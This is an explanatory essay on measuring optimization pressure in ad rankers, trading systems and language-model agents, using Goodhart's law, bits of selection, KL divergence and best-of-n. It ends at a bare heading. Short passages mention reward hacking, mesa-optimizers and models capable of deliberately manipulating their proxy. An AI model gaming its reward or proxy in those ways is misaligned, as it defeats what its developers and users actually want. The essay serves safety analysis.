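# Comparing the optimization pressure of ad rankers, trading systems and language-model agents

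## The three kinds of system and what a common scale would need

Optimization pressure is how strongly a process favours outcomes that score high on some measurable quantity, called the proxy. The proxy only imperfectly tracks the true objective, which is what the people who chose the proxy want. For example, an advertiser wants profitable customers, but the advertising platform's software picks ads by predicted purchases. An investor wants future profit, but a trading firm picks the rule that would have made the most money in the past. Someone who asks an AI system to repair a program wants a program that works, but the system's developers trained it to pass tests.

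Moderate pressure on a reasonable proxy usually serves the true objective. Past some point, the proxy may keep rising while the true objective falls, which researchers call overoptimization. Ad platforms and trading firms have pushed hard on their proxies for many years. AI agents that act through computers are newer, and many people worry about what happens as developers push harder on theirs. There is no agreed common scale for judging whether an agent is already under more pressure than an ad ranker, or how far either is from a level that would be catastrophic.

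### Goodhart's law

The idea that proxies fail under pressure is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked in 1975, about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Goodhart Taxonomy* (Garrabrant, 2017) split the law into four mechanisms, which *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) later defined more carefully. Garrabrant's examples come from basketball, where height correlates with ability.

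- Regressional: choosing the highest proxy score also chooses for error in the proxy, so a random seven-footer is probably a worse player than the best player, who is shorter.
- Extremal: at extreme values the usual relation between proxy and objective may no longer hold, and the tallest man on record needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal: raising the proxy by a route that does not run through the objective leaves the objective where it was, as anyone who takes up basketball in order to grow taller will discover.
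- Adversarial: other parties who know the proxy have a reason to fake it, and aspiring professionals may lie about their height.

These mechanisms respond to pressure differently. Garrabrant points out that when only the regressional kind is at work, the option with the highest proxy score is still the best bet, though its true value will fall short of its score. Extremal failure may not appear until the pressure is high enough to reach the strange region. Adversarial failure depends on which other agents are present and how capable they are. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, expected no adversarial failure in their experiments because their language models were too weak to manipulate the proxy on purpose, and they warned that their results might not hold for models that could. A level of pressure that is safe in a laboratory may therefore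 be unsafe in a market full of counterparties.

### Pressure, capability and harm

A formal definition helps to keep these three apart. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) defines an optimizer as a rule that takes a starting distribution over states of the world, a proxy and a number for power, and returns a new distribution. At zero power, the distribution does not change. As power rises, the expected proxy score never falls, and as power grows without limit, almost all the probability ends up on states that score close to the maximum. Because the definition does not include the true objective, it treats pressure as a relation between a process and its proxy, separate from whether anyone is harmed.

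In their railway example, two trains approach a junction with two switches, which allow four settings. People value these at 0.9 (both trains go straight on), 0.7 and 0.4 (one train turns) and 0 (both turn and crash). The settings start out equally likely, and the optimizer multiplies the probability of each by a factor that grows exponentially with its proxy score. If the proxy matches people's values exactly, an optimization power of 10 raises the average true value from 0.5 to about 0.87. If the crash scores 1.0 on the proxy and the other scores stay the same, the same power lowers the average from 0.5 to about 0.26.

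Experiments are consistent with this. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reports tests that increased the optimization pressure on imperfect proxies in many different small simulated environments. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, while the rest showed no such drop at any pressure tested.

Capability, the range of outcomes a system can bring about, is different from optimization pressure. Keeping only the top-scoring of a thousand answers from a language model applies far more pressure than taking a single answer, even though the model's parameters are the same. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, observe that most documented cases of reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted, are benign. In their model, random or simple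 behaviour is safe and catastrophe requires competence. For example, a coding agent that maintained an energy grid's software by acting at random would struggle to get a single change accepted, let alone black out a city. Strong pressure on a system with little reach is mostly a nuisance. This matters for ad rankers, which directly control only which ad appears in a slot.

### What the systems choose

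An ad ranker chooses which advertisements to show one person at one moment. Meta's engineering post on its Andromeda system (2024) describes a first stage that cuts tens of millions of candidate ads to a few thousand. Larger models then predict each ad's value to the person and to the advertiser and choose the final set. According to Google's *The ad auction*, the order of ads on its search page depends on a score that combines the advertiser's bid with the quality of the ad and its landing page, the context of the search and several other factors. The score therefore mixes predictions about people with the prices advertisers offer. The true objective is even less clear, because the viewer, the advertiser and the platform each have their own.

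A trading system chooses what to buy or sell, how much and when. It can take any position within the firm's limits on capital and risk. The score is typically the forecast return minus trading costs and a penalty for risk. The firm judges the forecasting rule by backtesting, which means running it on historical prices and adding up the profit it would have made. The firm's goal, however, is to profit on future prices.

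A language-model agent is a text-generating model that software runs in a loop, so that its output can run programs, edit files or call other services. It chooses a sequence of actions one step at a time, from more possible sequences than anyone could list. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) calls the record of one run a trajectory and what the run returns an artifact, for instance a software patch or a paper. An evaluator supplies a score, which stands in for a true quality that nobody can compute. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the evaluators that developers use in training: a model fitted to human preferences, another AI system acting as judge, or an automatic check such as a unit test.

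### Three points at which pressure enters

In training, which comes first, an algorithm adjusts a model's parameters over many examples to improve a score. For an agent under reinforcement learning, the evaluator provides that score, so training optimizes the proxy directly. Training an ad ranker makes its predictions of clicks and purchases more accurate, but those predictions exert no optimization pressure until some process uses them to make choices. Trading firms both fit forecasts to past prices and tune rules directly for backtested profit. Comparisons of training effort alone therefore call for caution. Meta (2026), in a post on its ads model GEM, reports training it at the scale of a language model, on several thousand processors, but much of that effort goes into predicting people's behavior rather than steering it.

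Designers then select among versions. Lees and Martin Montull (2025), engineers at Meta, say the company runs thousands of ads experiments at any one time. *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (Gao, Sunkara and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers compare each candidate model with the current reference version on stored data and decide which to propose for launch. Trading researchers do much the same when they try hundreds of rules and keep the one with the best backtest. Akhbari mentions AI systems that rewrite their own harness, the software around the model that manages its tools and memory, and keep the changes that raise a benchmark score.

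Selection is easy to undercount because the losing versions leave little trace in the product. It also blurs the boundary between the systems, because part of the pressure on Meta's ad ranker now comes from an agent. A Meta post (2026) describes the company's Ranking Engineer Agent, an AI agent that proposes changes to ad-ranking models, launches the training runs and builds on the results, while engineers approve its plans and budgets.

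At run time, the ranker sorts candidates whenever a page has a slot to fill, and the trading system picks orders whenever it updates its positions. An agent may return its first attempt, or it may make several and return the one that passes the most tests, so the user or developer partly controls its run-time pressure. Errors from earlier stages also affect these choices. If training left a ranker with inflated predictions for certain ads, sorting by prediction will bring those ads to the top.

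### What a shared scale must supply

Optimization pressure is measured against what would have happened otherwise, so the scale needs a baseline distribution of behaviour before optimization. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) proposed measuring how improbable a result at least as good would be if no optimizer were at work. That condition could be defined in several ways. An ad ranker's baseline could be a random eligible ad, the most popular ad or last month's model. Gao and colleagues use a rolling baseline, which moves as the reference model improves. This makes sense for engineers deciding what to launch, but it would not work as the zero of a pressure scale, because a ranker that had improved for ten years would register only the latest step. An agent's baseline might be the language model before reinforcement learning, or it might be random characters, in which case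 any grammatical sentence would be extremely improbable.

One commenter on mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) objected that finding the right default distribution is basically the whole problem. Getting a taco is easier in Berkeley than in a desert, and whoever sets the default probabilities has already decided how hard the task is. The objection seems right, and it means that two systems are comparable only when their baselines are comparable too, though it doesn't rule out a common scale.

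A scale also needs a unit of decision. Suppose a ranker picks the best of a thousand ads. A random pick would match it one time in a thousand. Random picks would match it on two independent page views one time in a million, and over a day's traffic almost never, although no single choice is any harder. Yudkowsky noticed the same ambiguity in the chess computer Deep Blue, whose programmers had to optimize only once, while the machine had to search afresh in every game. Whether one counts per decision or in total can therefore determine which scores higher, an agent that spends a day on one task or a ranker that makes an enormous number of tiny choices.

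The measured pressure also shouldn't depend on the proxy's units, since counting money in cents instead of dollars doesn't change how hard a system is optimizing. The power setting in the railway example fails this test, because after doubling every proxy score, a power of 5 does what previously took 10. Karwowski and colleagues define pressure by the weakness of a term that keeps behaviour random, and their measure has the same defect. This is harmless within one study where all rewards are on a standard range, but it means neither measure can be used to compare a system scored on trading profits with one scored on unit tests.

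The defect is harder to remove than one might expect. In *Optimisation Measures* (2023), mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel set six formal conditions for a measure built on a utility function, a numerical rating of outcomes. The measure should vary continuously. It should stay the same when the ratings are rescaled, and when a constant is added to them. It should be zero when the expected rating does not change, and higher whenever the expected rating is higher. Its value for a gamble between two results should be the average of its values for each, weighted by their probabilities. They proved that the only measures meeting all six conditions are the expected rating itself, with some choice of zero and unit. In their simplest example, the unit is the gap in rating between two fixed outcomes. Such a unit can't be used to compare an ad ranker with a trading system, because there is no pair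 of outcomes that both systems' proxies rate.

At least one of these conditions therefore has to be dropped. Measures that use only the ranking of outcomes avoid the problem of units, but they ignore how much better one outcome is than another. Garrabrant suggested dropping the averaging condition instead. This would define the amount of optimization as the smallest change to the baseline that would have produced a result at least as good, and wasted motion would not count.

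Finally, the scale needs a link to loss of true value, which is the most important requirement for safety. The railway example shows that pressure alone cannot provide this link, since a power of 10 was beneficial with one proxy and disastrous with another. The link has to depend on the proxy's errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that whether extreme optimization is useless or harmful depends on how common very large errors are. Cross and colleagues define a catastrophic proxy only in the limit of unlimited power, so their definition gives no finite level at which to stop. The most one can reasonably want is a separate danger threshold for each proxy, the level of pressure on that proxy beyond which the loss would be catastrophic and no longer local.

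Four measures could serve as the common scale. Bits of selection measure how unlikely the baseline would be to do at least as well, with each additional bit halving the probability. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the optimized system's behaviour has moved from that of the base policy, the system before optimization. A best-of-n equivalent is the number of attempts one would have to draw from the base policy, keeping only the top scorer, to match the optimizer on a stated quantity. Search compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to find or choose the output.

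Search compute measures effort, while the other measures describe results. A reader of Yudkowsky's post complained early on that a measure based on results doesn't count the trials behind them. Another commenter later proposed reserving "power" for what an observer sees in the outcome and "effort" for the resources the search uses. The same result can take very different amounts of effort, because a clever method may find in a second what a crude one would not find in a year.

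## Bits of selection

To apply the measure in Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power*, one ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best by whatever the system works to raise, which for ad rankers, trading systems and agents is the proxy. One then finds the probability that the baseline would do at least as well as the system did, and takes minus the base-2 logarithm:

bits of selection = −log₂ (baseline probability of an outcome at least as good)

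Suppose there are eight possible outcomes, all equally likely under the baseline, and the system achieves the second best. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the probability is 1/4 and the score is 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits and the worst 0. *Optimization* (2008), an earlier post by Yudkowsky, equates 20 bits with hitting a one-in-a-million target. The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable when probabilities are very small. For example, a Toyota Corolla contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms, and almost no arrangement of them is a car. Bits from independent tasks add, so a ranker's total grows with its traffic.

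When a system's results vary, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* averages the number of bits over the system's possible outcomes. Picking at random therefore scores above zero, averaging about 1.1 bits with eight outcomes and about 1.4 with very many finely ranked ones. Only a process that is certain to get the worst outcome scores zero. The score for random picking hardly matters next to 20 bits, but an average of 2 bits is not far above it.

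The ranking of outcomes has to be fixed before the result is known. Otherwise, any sequence of 30 coin flips could score 30 bits, because someone could say afterwards that exactly that sequence was the goal. Yudkowsky's answer is that a claim about a system's goal must improve predictions of what happens next. Identifying the goal is a serious difficulty for anyone studying evolution or alien machinery, but a smaller one here, because the developers of a ranker or an agent usually have the proxy written down.

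### The same outcome against different baselines

The same system, achieving the same second-best result out of eight outcomes, gets a different score if the baseline changes. If either of the top two outcomes would have happened half the time under the baseline, the score is 1 bit. If either would have happened only one time in 1,024, the score is 10 bits.

A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of a robot that tidies a room. The owner believes the room would have only a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot, so the robot scores 11 bits. If a flatmate tidied up every other day, the same work would score 1 bit. Critics in the discussion objected that this seems to make optimization a fact about the owner's beliefs. The robot's defender replied that one can leave beliefs out by setting up the same messy room twice, once with the robot and once without,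 and recording what happens.

That reply works fairly well for deployed software. A platform can withhold its ranker from some page views and compare the results with the rest. But the engineers still have to choose what replaces the ranker on those page views, which means choosing a baseline again.

Sometimes it isn't clear what removing the optimizer would mean. A commenter on the follow-up post by mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel quotes an example from the essay *Meaning and Agency*, in which a friend drives you to the airport through streets you don't know. The baseline is a driver who turns at random. But you expect your friend to get you there by whatever route, so you don't believe that random-looking turns would leave you lost. To construct the baseline, you have to remove the friend's skill from your picture of the world and leave everything else unchanged, and there is no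 general method for doing this. Language-model agents raise the same problem, because the model that remains without reinforcement learning can already write programs.

People can also use their own competence as a baseline without noticing. Yudkowsky observes that people give little credit for a solution they find obvious, because it seems probable to them, even if a chimpanzee could never have found it. He thinks this partly explains why some people saw no progress in AI at the time. An agent's software patch may likewise score thousands of bits when the baseline is random characters, but almost none when it is a competent programmer.

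The simplest version of the measure counts outcomes instead of weighting them by probability, so adding impossible outcomes to the list can inflate the result. One commenter imagined a list that starts with "the laws of physics continue unbroken" and goes on with a vast number of ways of breaking them. By a plain count, anything that "prefers" the first item is an extremely powerful optimizer. Weighting by probability removes the problem because impossible outcomes get no weight. The same problem arises in practice when an ad database contains many ads that could never run in the viewer's country. Counting them would add bits to every choice the ranker makes, though it never had to reject them.

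### Bits spent in training and at run time

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) use the same unit in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* to ask where optimization happens. They measure optimization power by the number of times an optimizer can halve its search space. Training halves the space of possible policies, the rules by which a system acts. It may also produce a mesa-optimizer, a system that runs its own search and narrows down its possible actions at run time. They argue that a given level of performance requires some minimum total number of halvings, which can happen at either stage.

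Their model has N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has P bits to spend. Producing a system that can contribute x bits of its own at run time costs f(x) of them, and training has to spread the rest over all N situations. Each situation therefore receives

(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits, and the model assumes that training settles on the x that makes this largest.

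For example, if P is 1,000 and f(x) is x², the best choice with 10 kinds of situation is x = 5. Each situation then receives 102.5 bits, nearly all from training. With 40 kinds, the best choice is x = 20, and each situation receives 35 bits, 20 of them from the system's own search. Building a system that searches on the spot is therefore more useful when the world is more varied. Hubinger and colleagues point to chess and Go, where the best programs of the time combined training with an explicit search through possible moves.

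They call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. One that matters for any common scale is that P is roughly proportional to the number of training steps, which makes it a measure of effort. Yudkowsky's bits depend only on the result, so a training step that improves nothing adds no bits. The formula also adds halvings of a space of policies to halvings of a space of actions, as though a bit of one could always replace a bit of the other.

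Still, the model shows how a score per decision can hide earlier optimization pressure. Suppose a trading firm tries thousands of rules, keeps one and runs it unchanged for a year. The firm's selection counts if the baseline is another rule from the same set, but not if the baseline is the chosen rule itself. Outcomes alone also can't show who did the optimizing. Hubinger and colleagues note that a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything. A random lump of plastic would rarely do as well, so the result scores many bits, but it was the designer who did the searching.

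### How much better the outcome is

The measure uses only the ranking of outcomes, so the size of the gaps between them makes no difference. If the eight outcomes are worth 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 7, the second best scores 2 bits and is worth 6, well above the baseline average of 3.5. If the best outcome is instead worth 1,000, the second best still scores 2 bits, but the baseline average rises to about 128, so leaving the outcome to chance has a higher expected value than getting the second best.

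Many bits of selection can also add little value. Stuart Armstrong's *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) remarks that nobody need fear an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only a tiny bit better. A commenter there explained why. If values run from 0 to 1 and half of all solutions are worth at least 0.99, one bit of selection is enough to reach 0.99, and a hundred more can add at most 0.01.

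Averaging bits over uncertain outcomes can give a higher score to an action with a lower expected value. Mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel give an example with three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4. An action certain to produce the middle outcome has an expected value of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. A coin flip between the best and worst outcomes has an expected value of 2 but scores 0.79 bits.

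They reviewed several ways of bringing utilities, meaning numerical values for outcomes, into the measure, and proposed their own, which replaces the share of probability with a share of value. They measured each outcome's utility relative to that of the worst outcome, then calculated what fraction of the baseline's expected utility came from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. The score is minus the logarithm of that fraction. As they intended, rescaling the utilities or adding a constant to them doesn't change the score.

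This repair fails because the score depends on how bad the worst outcome is, even if that outcome never occurs. In the example with values from 0 to 7, the second best scores 1.1 bits. Adding an imaginary outcome worth −100, with zero probability, raises the score to 1.96 bits. Mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel describe the danger as a score that shrinks toward zero, but under their formula the score rises. As the imaginary outcome gets worse, the differences among the real ones stop mattering and the score returns to the original 2 bits, which cancels the repair. The effect is much larger in a lottery where a one-in-a-million jackpot is the only outcome with any value. All of the baseline's expected utility comes from the jackpot, so a system that reliably wins it scores zero. Adding an impossible outcome as far below the rest as the jackpot is above them raises the score to about 19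 bits.

One reader suggested measuring from the status quo instead of the worst outcome. If that means the baseline's expected utility, the gains and losses around it cancel and the formula divides by zero. Other reference points can produce negative scores, and the scores still depend on which point is chosen. Alex Altair had earlier proposed something like a percentage gain, the change in expected utility divided by its starting size. Changing the units of utility doesn't affect this measure, but adding a constant does. For example, a trader who turns $100 into $110 has gained 10%, or 1% if the accounts also include $900 in savings.

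John Wentworth's approach starts from information theory, where an efficient code uses −log₂ q bits to describe an outcome with probability q, so more probable outcomes get shorter descriptions. Wentworth showed that one can turn any utility function over finitely many outcomes into a probability distribution by making each outcome's probability proportional to 2 raised to the power of its utility. In the code for that distribution, the expected description length equals a constant minus the expected utility, so maximizing expected utility is the same as minimizing the expected number of bits needed to describe the outcome.

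The equivalence is correct, but it doesn't determine a scale for utility. One extra unit of expected utility always saves one bit, whatever the unit is. If a trading system earns an extra $10, it has saved 10 bits when its owner counts in dollars and 1,000 when the owner counts in cents. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* thought the scale might become meaningful for real systems, which favour better options without always choosing the best, because the size of the utilities would then determine how strongly those systems favour better options. Someone replied by asking where that scale would come from, and nobody in the thread had an answer.

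Another commenter wanted to drop bits. Once utilities are involved, the baseline values can have any distribution, so there is no reason for a sensible measure of improvement to behave like a count of halvings. The commenter proposed measuring improvement in standard deviations above the baseline average or, where utility has an upper limit, as a fraction of the largest possible gain. The same second-best outcome scores as follows under each approach.

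| Measure | Values 0 to 7 | All values × 100 | Impossible outcome worth −100 added | Best outcome worth 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits of selection | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Value above the worst outcome, in bits | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.96 | 0.02 |
| Description length saved against the baseline average, in bits | 2.5 | 250 | 2.5 | −121.6 |
| Standard deviations above the baseline average | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.09 | −0.37 |
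| Fraction of the largest possible gain | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | −0.14 |

The last two rows behave best, though each has a weakness. Some distributions with very heavy tails have no finite standard deviation. The largest possible gain depends on the best outcome listed, so including an impossible but wonderful outcome would shrink every score. Garrabrant's proposal uses KL divergence to measure the smallest change to the baseline that would do as well. It keeps information-theoretic units and still responds to expected utility.

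Altair came to defend the original version, on the view that optimization is movement up a ranking and that utilities belong to a different subject, the choice between gambles. That seems about right for measuring pressure. A ranker that sorts ads by positive scores would pick the same ad if those scores were squared, so the ranking alone determines its choice. The gaps between scores matter for estimating how much value is lost to an error in the proxy, which bits alone can't measure.

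### Effort and resources

A reader of *Optimization* pointed out that exhaustive search usually wins when time and evaluations are unlimited, because the score leaves out the work behind a result. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, objected that the size of a target is a poor guide to difficulty. A tiny target in a gigantic space is easy to find if the whole space slopes toward it, while a larger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to hit if nothing in the space indicates where it is. A commenter on Armstrong's post compared finding the number that, added to x, gives z with finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. The two tasks can be set up so that random guessing has the same chance at both, and a correct answer then earns the same number of bits. A pocket calculator can do the first, but no known method is fast on every large instance of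 the second.

Yudkowsky replied that difficulty, optimization power and intelligence are three separate things. A vastly better programmer might find it trivial to write the chess program Deep Blue, but the program would play no worse. He defines intelligence as optimization power divided by the resources used. In the discussion of Armstrong's post, a defender of the measure added that exhaustive search wins only if it has time to finish. An AI that will be destroyed in a year, and spends that year trying options in order, achieves nothing, so it scores low. The critic largely accepted this, but noted that the same search would get different scores if it ran for ten minutes or ten years. The score therefore has to belong to a particular system, with its hardware and time limit, and not to an algorithm in the abstract, which is a minor limitation when measuring deployed systems.

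It is better to report bits of selection and resources side by side than to divide one by the other. With random search, doubling the number of tries adds only about one bit. A million tries yield roughly 20 bits and a billion roughly 30, so the longer search looks hundreds of times less efficient per try, although the method is identical. What counts as a resource also varies with the goal, as a commenter on Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence* (2008) argued.

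Even then, someone has to decide which resources to include. In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) address this problem for a different kind of bit, the information a system acquires about its environment, which they measure per joule of energy. They prove that if blank memory comes from outside the accounting boundary and isn't counted, a system can in principle store information while giving off arbitrarily little heat, so its apparent efficiency has no upper limit. They recommend that anyone reporting such a figure state the boundary, the time horizon, the level of detail, the baseline energy use and the method of estimation. A trained model resembles that uncounted memory, because an agent that solves a task at the first attempt appears very efficient if the resources used to train it are left out.

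### What to fix before quoting a number

Measuring bits of selection starts with choosing an outcome space. For an ad ranker, the outcome could be the ad that appears or the purchase that may follow, though the purchase also depends on the viewer. The level of detail also affects the measurement. If an agent's only outcomes are "passes all the tests" and "fails", and the base policy passes on one attempt in four, no patch can score more than 2 bits, however hard the agent searched.

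The number of bits also depends on how outcomes are ranked. Ranking by the proxy measures pressure on the proxy, and ranking by the true objective gives a different number for the same outcome. An ad might be one in a million by predicted purchases but one in eight by profit to the advertiser, which is about 20 bits against 3. That gap would be useful to know, but usually nobody can measure the true objective.

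The baseline must be something one can sample from or calculate. Yudkowsky conceded that exact figures can't be obtained for the vast majority of real problems. Sampling takes about a million attempts on average to draw one baseline result that matches a 20-bit outcome, and about a trillion for a 40-bit outcome. For outcomes too rare to sample, any figure depends on an assumption about the shape of the baseline's extreme tail.

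A usable statement might therefore be: "The agent achieved 6 bits of selection per task, with patches ranked by the share of tests passed and compared with single attempts by the same model before reinforcement learning." A reader needs both the ranking and the baseline to judge whether 6 bits is a lot.

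## KL divergence and best-of-n equivalents

Bits of selection use one fact about the baseline, the chance that it would do at least as well. KL divergence uses the baseline's whole distribution. For every output y that the optimized policy π might produce, one takes the logarithm of how much likelier y is under π than under the base policy π₀. One then averages these logarithms, weighting each by how often π produces that output:

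KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) ln [π(y) / π₀(y)]

KL divergence computed with natural logarithms is in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that engineers often call it "KL distance" although it isn't a true distance. Swapping the two policies generally changes its value.

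The simplest case has two outcomes. Suppose a coding agent either passes its tests or fails them, and optimization raises its pass rate from δ to p. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) gives the formula for this case:

KL = p ln(p/δ) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − δ))

If the pass rate rises from 25% to 75%, the KL is 0.55 nats. If it rises to 100%, the KL is ln 4, or 1.39 nats, which is 2 bits and equals the bits of selection for passing. The KL in the opposite direction is infinite for this second case, because the base policy sometimes fails and the optimized agent never does.

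KL divergence doesn't depend on which outcome is better. If an agent that originally failed 75% of the time learns to fail every time, its KL divergence from its original behaviour is ln(4/3), or 0.29 nats. KL divergence measures how far behaviour has moved, so it measures optimization pressure only to the extent that the proxy caused the move.

A small KL can also allow a large change in the probability of a rare action. One nat can raise a one-in-a-million action to a probability of about 9.5%, and a one-in-a-trillion action to about 4.3%. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* proves that, for a fixed KL, the highest reachable probability shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln(1/δ), where δ is the action's starting probability.

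### The KL of best-of-n

We can calculate the KL for best-of-n without knowing anything about the proxy except that no two outputs tie. An output's percentile u is the share of the base policy's outputs that score lower. A single draw's percentile is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n draws falls below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its probability density at u is n·uⁿ⁻¹. A single draw has density 1 everywhere, so best-of-n is n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as a single draw to produce an output at percentile u.

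The KL is the average logarithm of this ratio, which is ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. For the best of n draws, ln u averages −1/n. Therefore

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For the best of 1,000, this gives 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91 nats, or 8.5 bits. Changing the proxy's units doesn't change the result, because the derivation uses only the ranking.

Many papers treated this formula as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that in general it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As n grows, best-of-n almost always returns the better output, but this only raises that output's probability from one half to nearly one. The true KL therefore never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 5.91 nats at n = 1,000 and keeps growing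 with n.

We can see why the formula is never too low by dividing the line from 0 to 1 into one segment per output, ordered by score, with each segment's length equal to the output's base probability. Sampling from the base policy is then equivalent to picking a random point and returning the output whose segment contains it. Best-of-n picks n random points and uses the highest. The formula is exact for the points. Many points share an output, so going from points to outputs discards information, which can never increase a KL divergence. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) uses this principle, known as the data processing inequality, to extend the bound beyond finite sets of outputs. The formula is also exact for outputs when scores are continuous and each output has its own score.

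Beirami and colleagues also showed that if no output has a base probability above δ, the formula overstates the KL by at most 2n(n − 1)δ nats. For the best of 1,000, this guarantees an error below 0.01 nats if every output has a probability below about 5 in a billion. Long passages usually meet that condition, but short answers do not. When the researchers tested a 9-billion-parameter model on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already quite inaccurate at about 20 draws.

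### One procedure, several sizes

If the proxy scores of the base policy's outputs follow a normal distribution, the best of 1,000 draws scores on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. The optimization pressure of this selection can also be stated as its KL divergence from the base policy, which is 5.91 nats.

Yudkowsky's score gives a third number. An outcome at quantile u scores −log₂(1 − u) bits. In nats, the score of a single random draw follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so the average score for best-of-n is the expected maximum of n independent draws from that distribution, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. For n = 1,000 that is 7.49 nats, or 10.8 bits, compared with 8.5 bits of KL divergence.

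The two figures differ because bits of selection measure how rare the result was, while KL measures how much more likely the procedure made it. If one of the thousand draws is a one-in-a-million output, it counts as 20 bits of selection. But best-of-1,000 cannot make any output more than a thousand times as likely as it is in a single draw, so the output's log ratio is at most 10 bits. Even a single random draw averages 1.4 bits of selection, although its KL is zero. For large n, the gap approaches about 2.3 bits.

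KL also limits how much the average proxy score can rise. Mroueh proved that when the base policy's scores have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, no policy can raise the average by more than σ√(2·KL). *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (2026) derives the same ceiling by first showing that, with σ = 1, the gain is at most λ/2 + KL/λ for every positive λ. Setting λ to √(2·KL) minimizes this bound, giving √(2·KL). At 5.91 nats, the ceiling is about 3.4 standard deviations, and best-of-1,000 comes within 6% of it with a gain of 3.2. Proxies with heavier tails can rise further.

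The ceiling applies to every algorithm, but some come closer to it than others. Beirami and colleagues also studied a procedure that draws from the base policy until an output reaches a set threshold. If a single draw reaches the threshold with probability w, the KL is exactly ln(1/w), which is the bits-of-selection formula in nats. When w is one in a thousand, the procedure needs 1,000 draws on average and has a KL of 6.91 nats, about one nat more than best-of-1,000. It also gains slightly more, about 3.4 standard deviations. Lowering the threshold until the KL matches that of best-of-1,000, 5.91 nats, reduces the gain to about 3.1 standard deviations, which is less than best-of-1,000 achieves. Beirami and colleagues conclude that best-of-n gains more for a given KL, while sampling to a threshold gains more for a given amount of computation.

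### The best trade between proxy score and KL

Developers who train a language model by reinforcement learning often subtract a penalty, λ times the KL from the base policy, from the average proxy score. Lambert describes this as the most popular way, as of 2026, to stop training from human feedback going too far. The policy that maximizes the penalized score is the base policy reweighted exponentially by the proxy score r:

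π\*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/λ) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting the formula for π\* into the objective gives any policy π a penalized score of λ ln Z − λ·KL(π‖π\*). Only the last term depends on π. It is never positive and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* maximizes the score. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves that this optimum is unique when the scores are bounded.

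Suppose a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0 for the coding agent that passes its tests a quarter of the time. With λ = 1, the optimum multiplies the odds of passing by e, which raises the pass rate to 48%. With λ = 0.25, it multiplies the odds by about 55, and the pass rate reaches 95%. Outputs with equal scores keep their original proportions, so if one correct solution was ten times as common as another before optimization, it remains ten times as common. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) stress this property in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*. They also note that developers don't always apply an explicit penalty, but they consider the formula a reasonable model even then, because training starts from the base policy and rarely runs to convergence.

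The optimizer in Cross and colleagues' railway example does the same reweighting, with "power" in place of 1/λ. At a power of 10, optimizing the faithful proxy gives a policy with a KL divergence of 0.99 nats from the starting distribution. Optimizing the proxy that ranks the crash highest gives a more harmful policy, under which the trains crash about 70% of the time, but its KL divergence is only 0.66 nats.

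Reporting the KL a policy has reached, instead of its power setting, avoids dependence on the proxy's units. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) proves that this KL never falls as the reweighting strength β = 1/λ increases. For the normally distributed proxy, reweighting shifts the whole bell curve up by β without changing its width. The gain is then β and the KL is β²/2, so the gain equals √(2·KL), which is exactly the ceiling. At 5.91 nats, the reweighted policy gains an average of 3.44 standard deviations, compared with 3.24 for best-of-1,000.

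### How close best-of-n comes to the optimum

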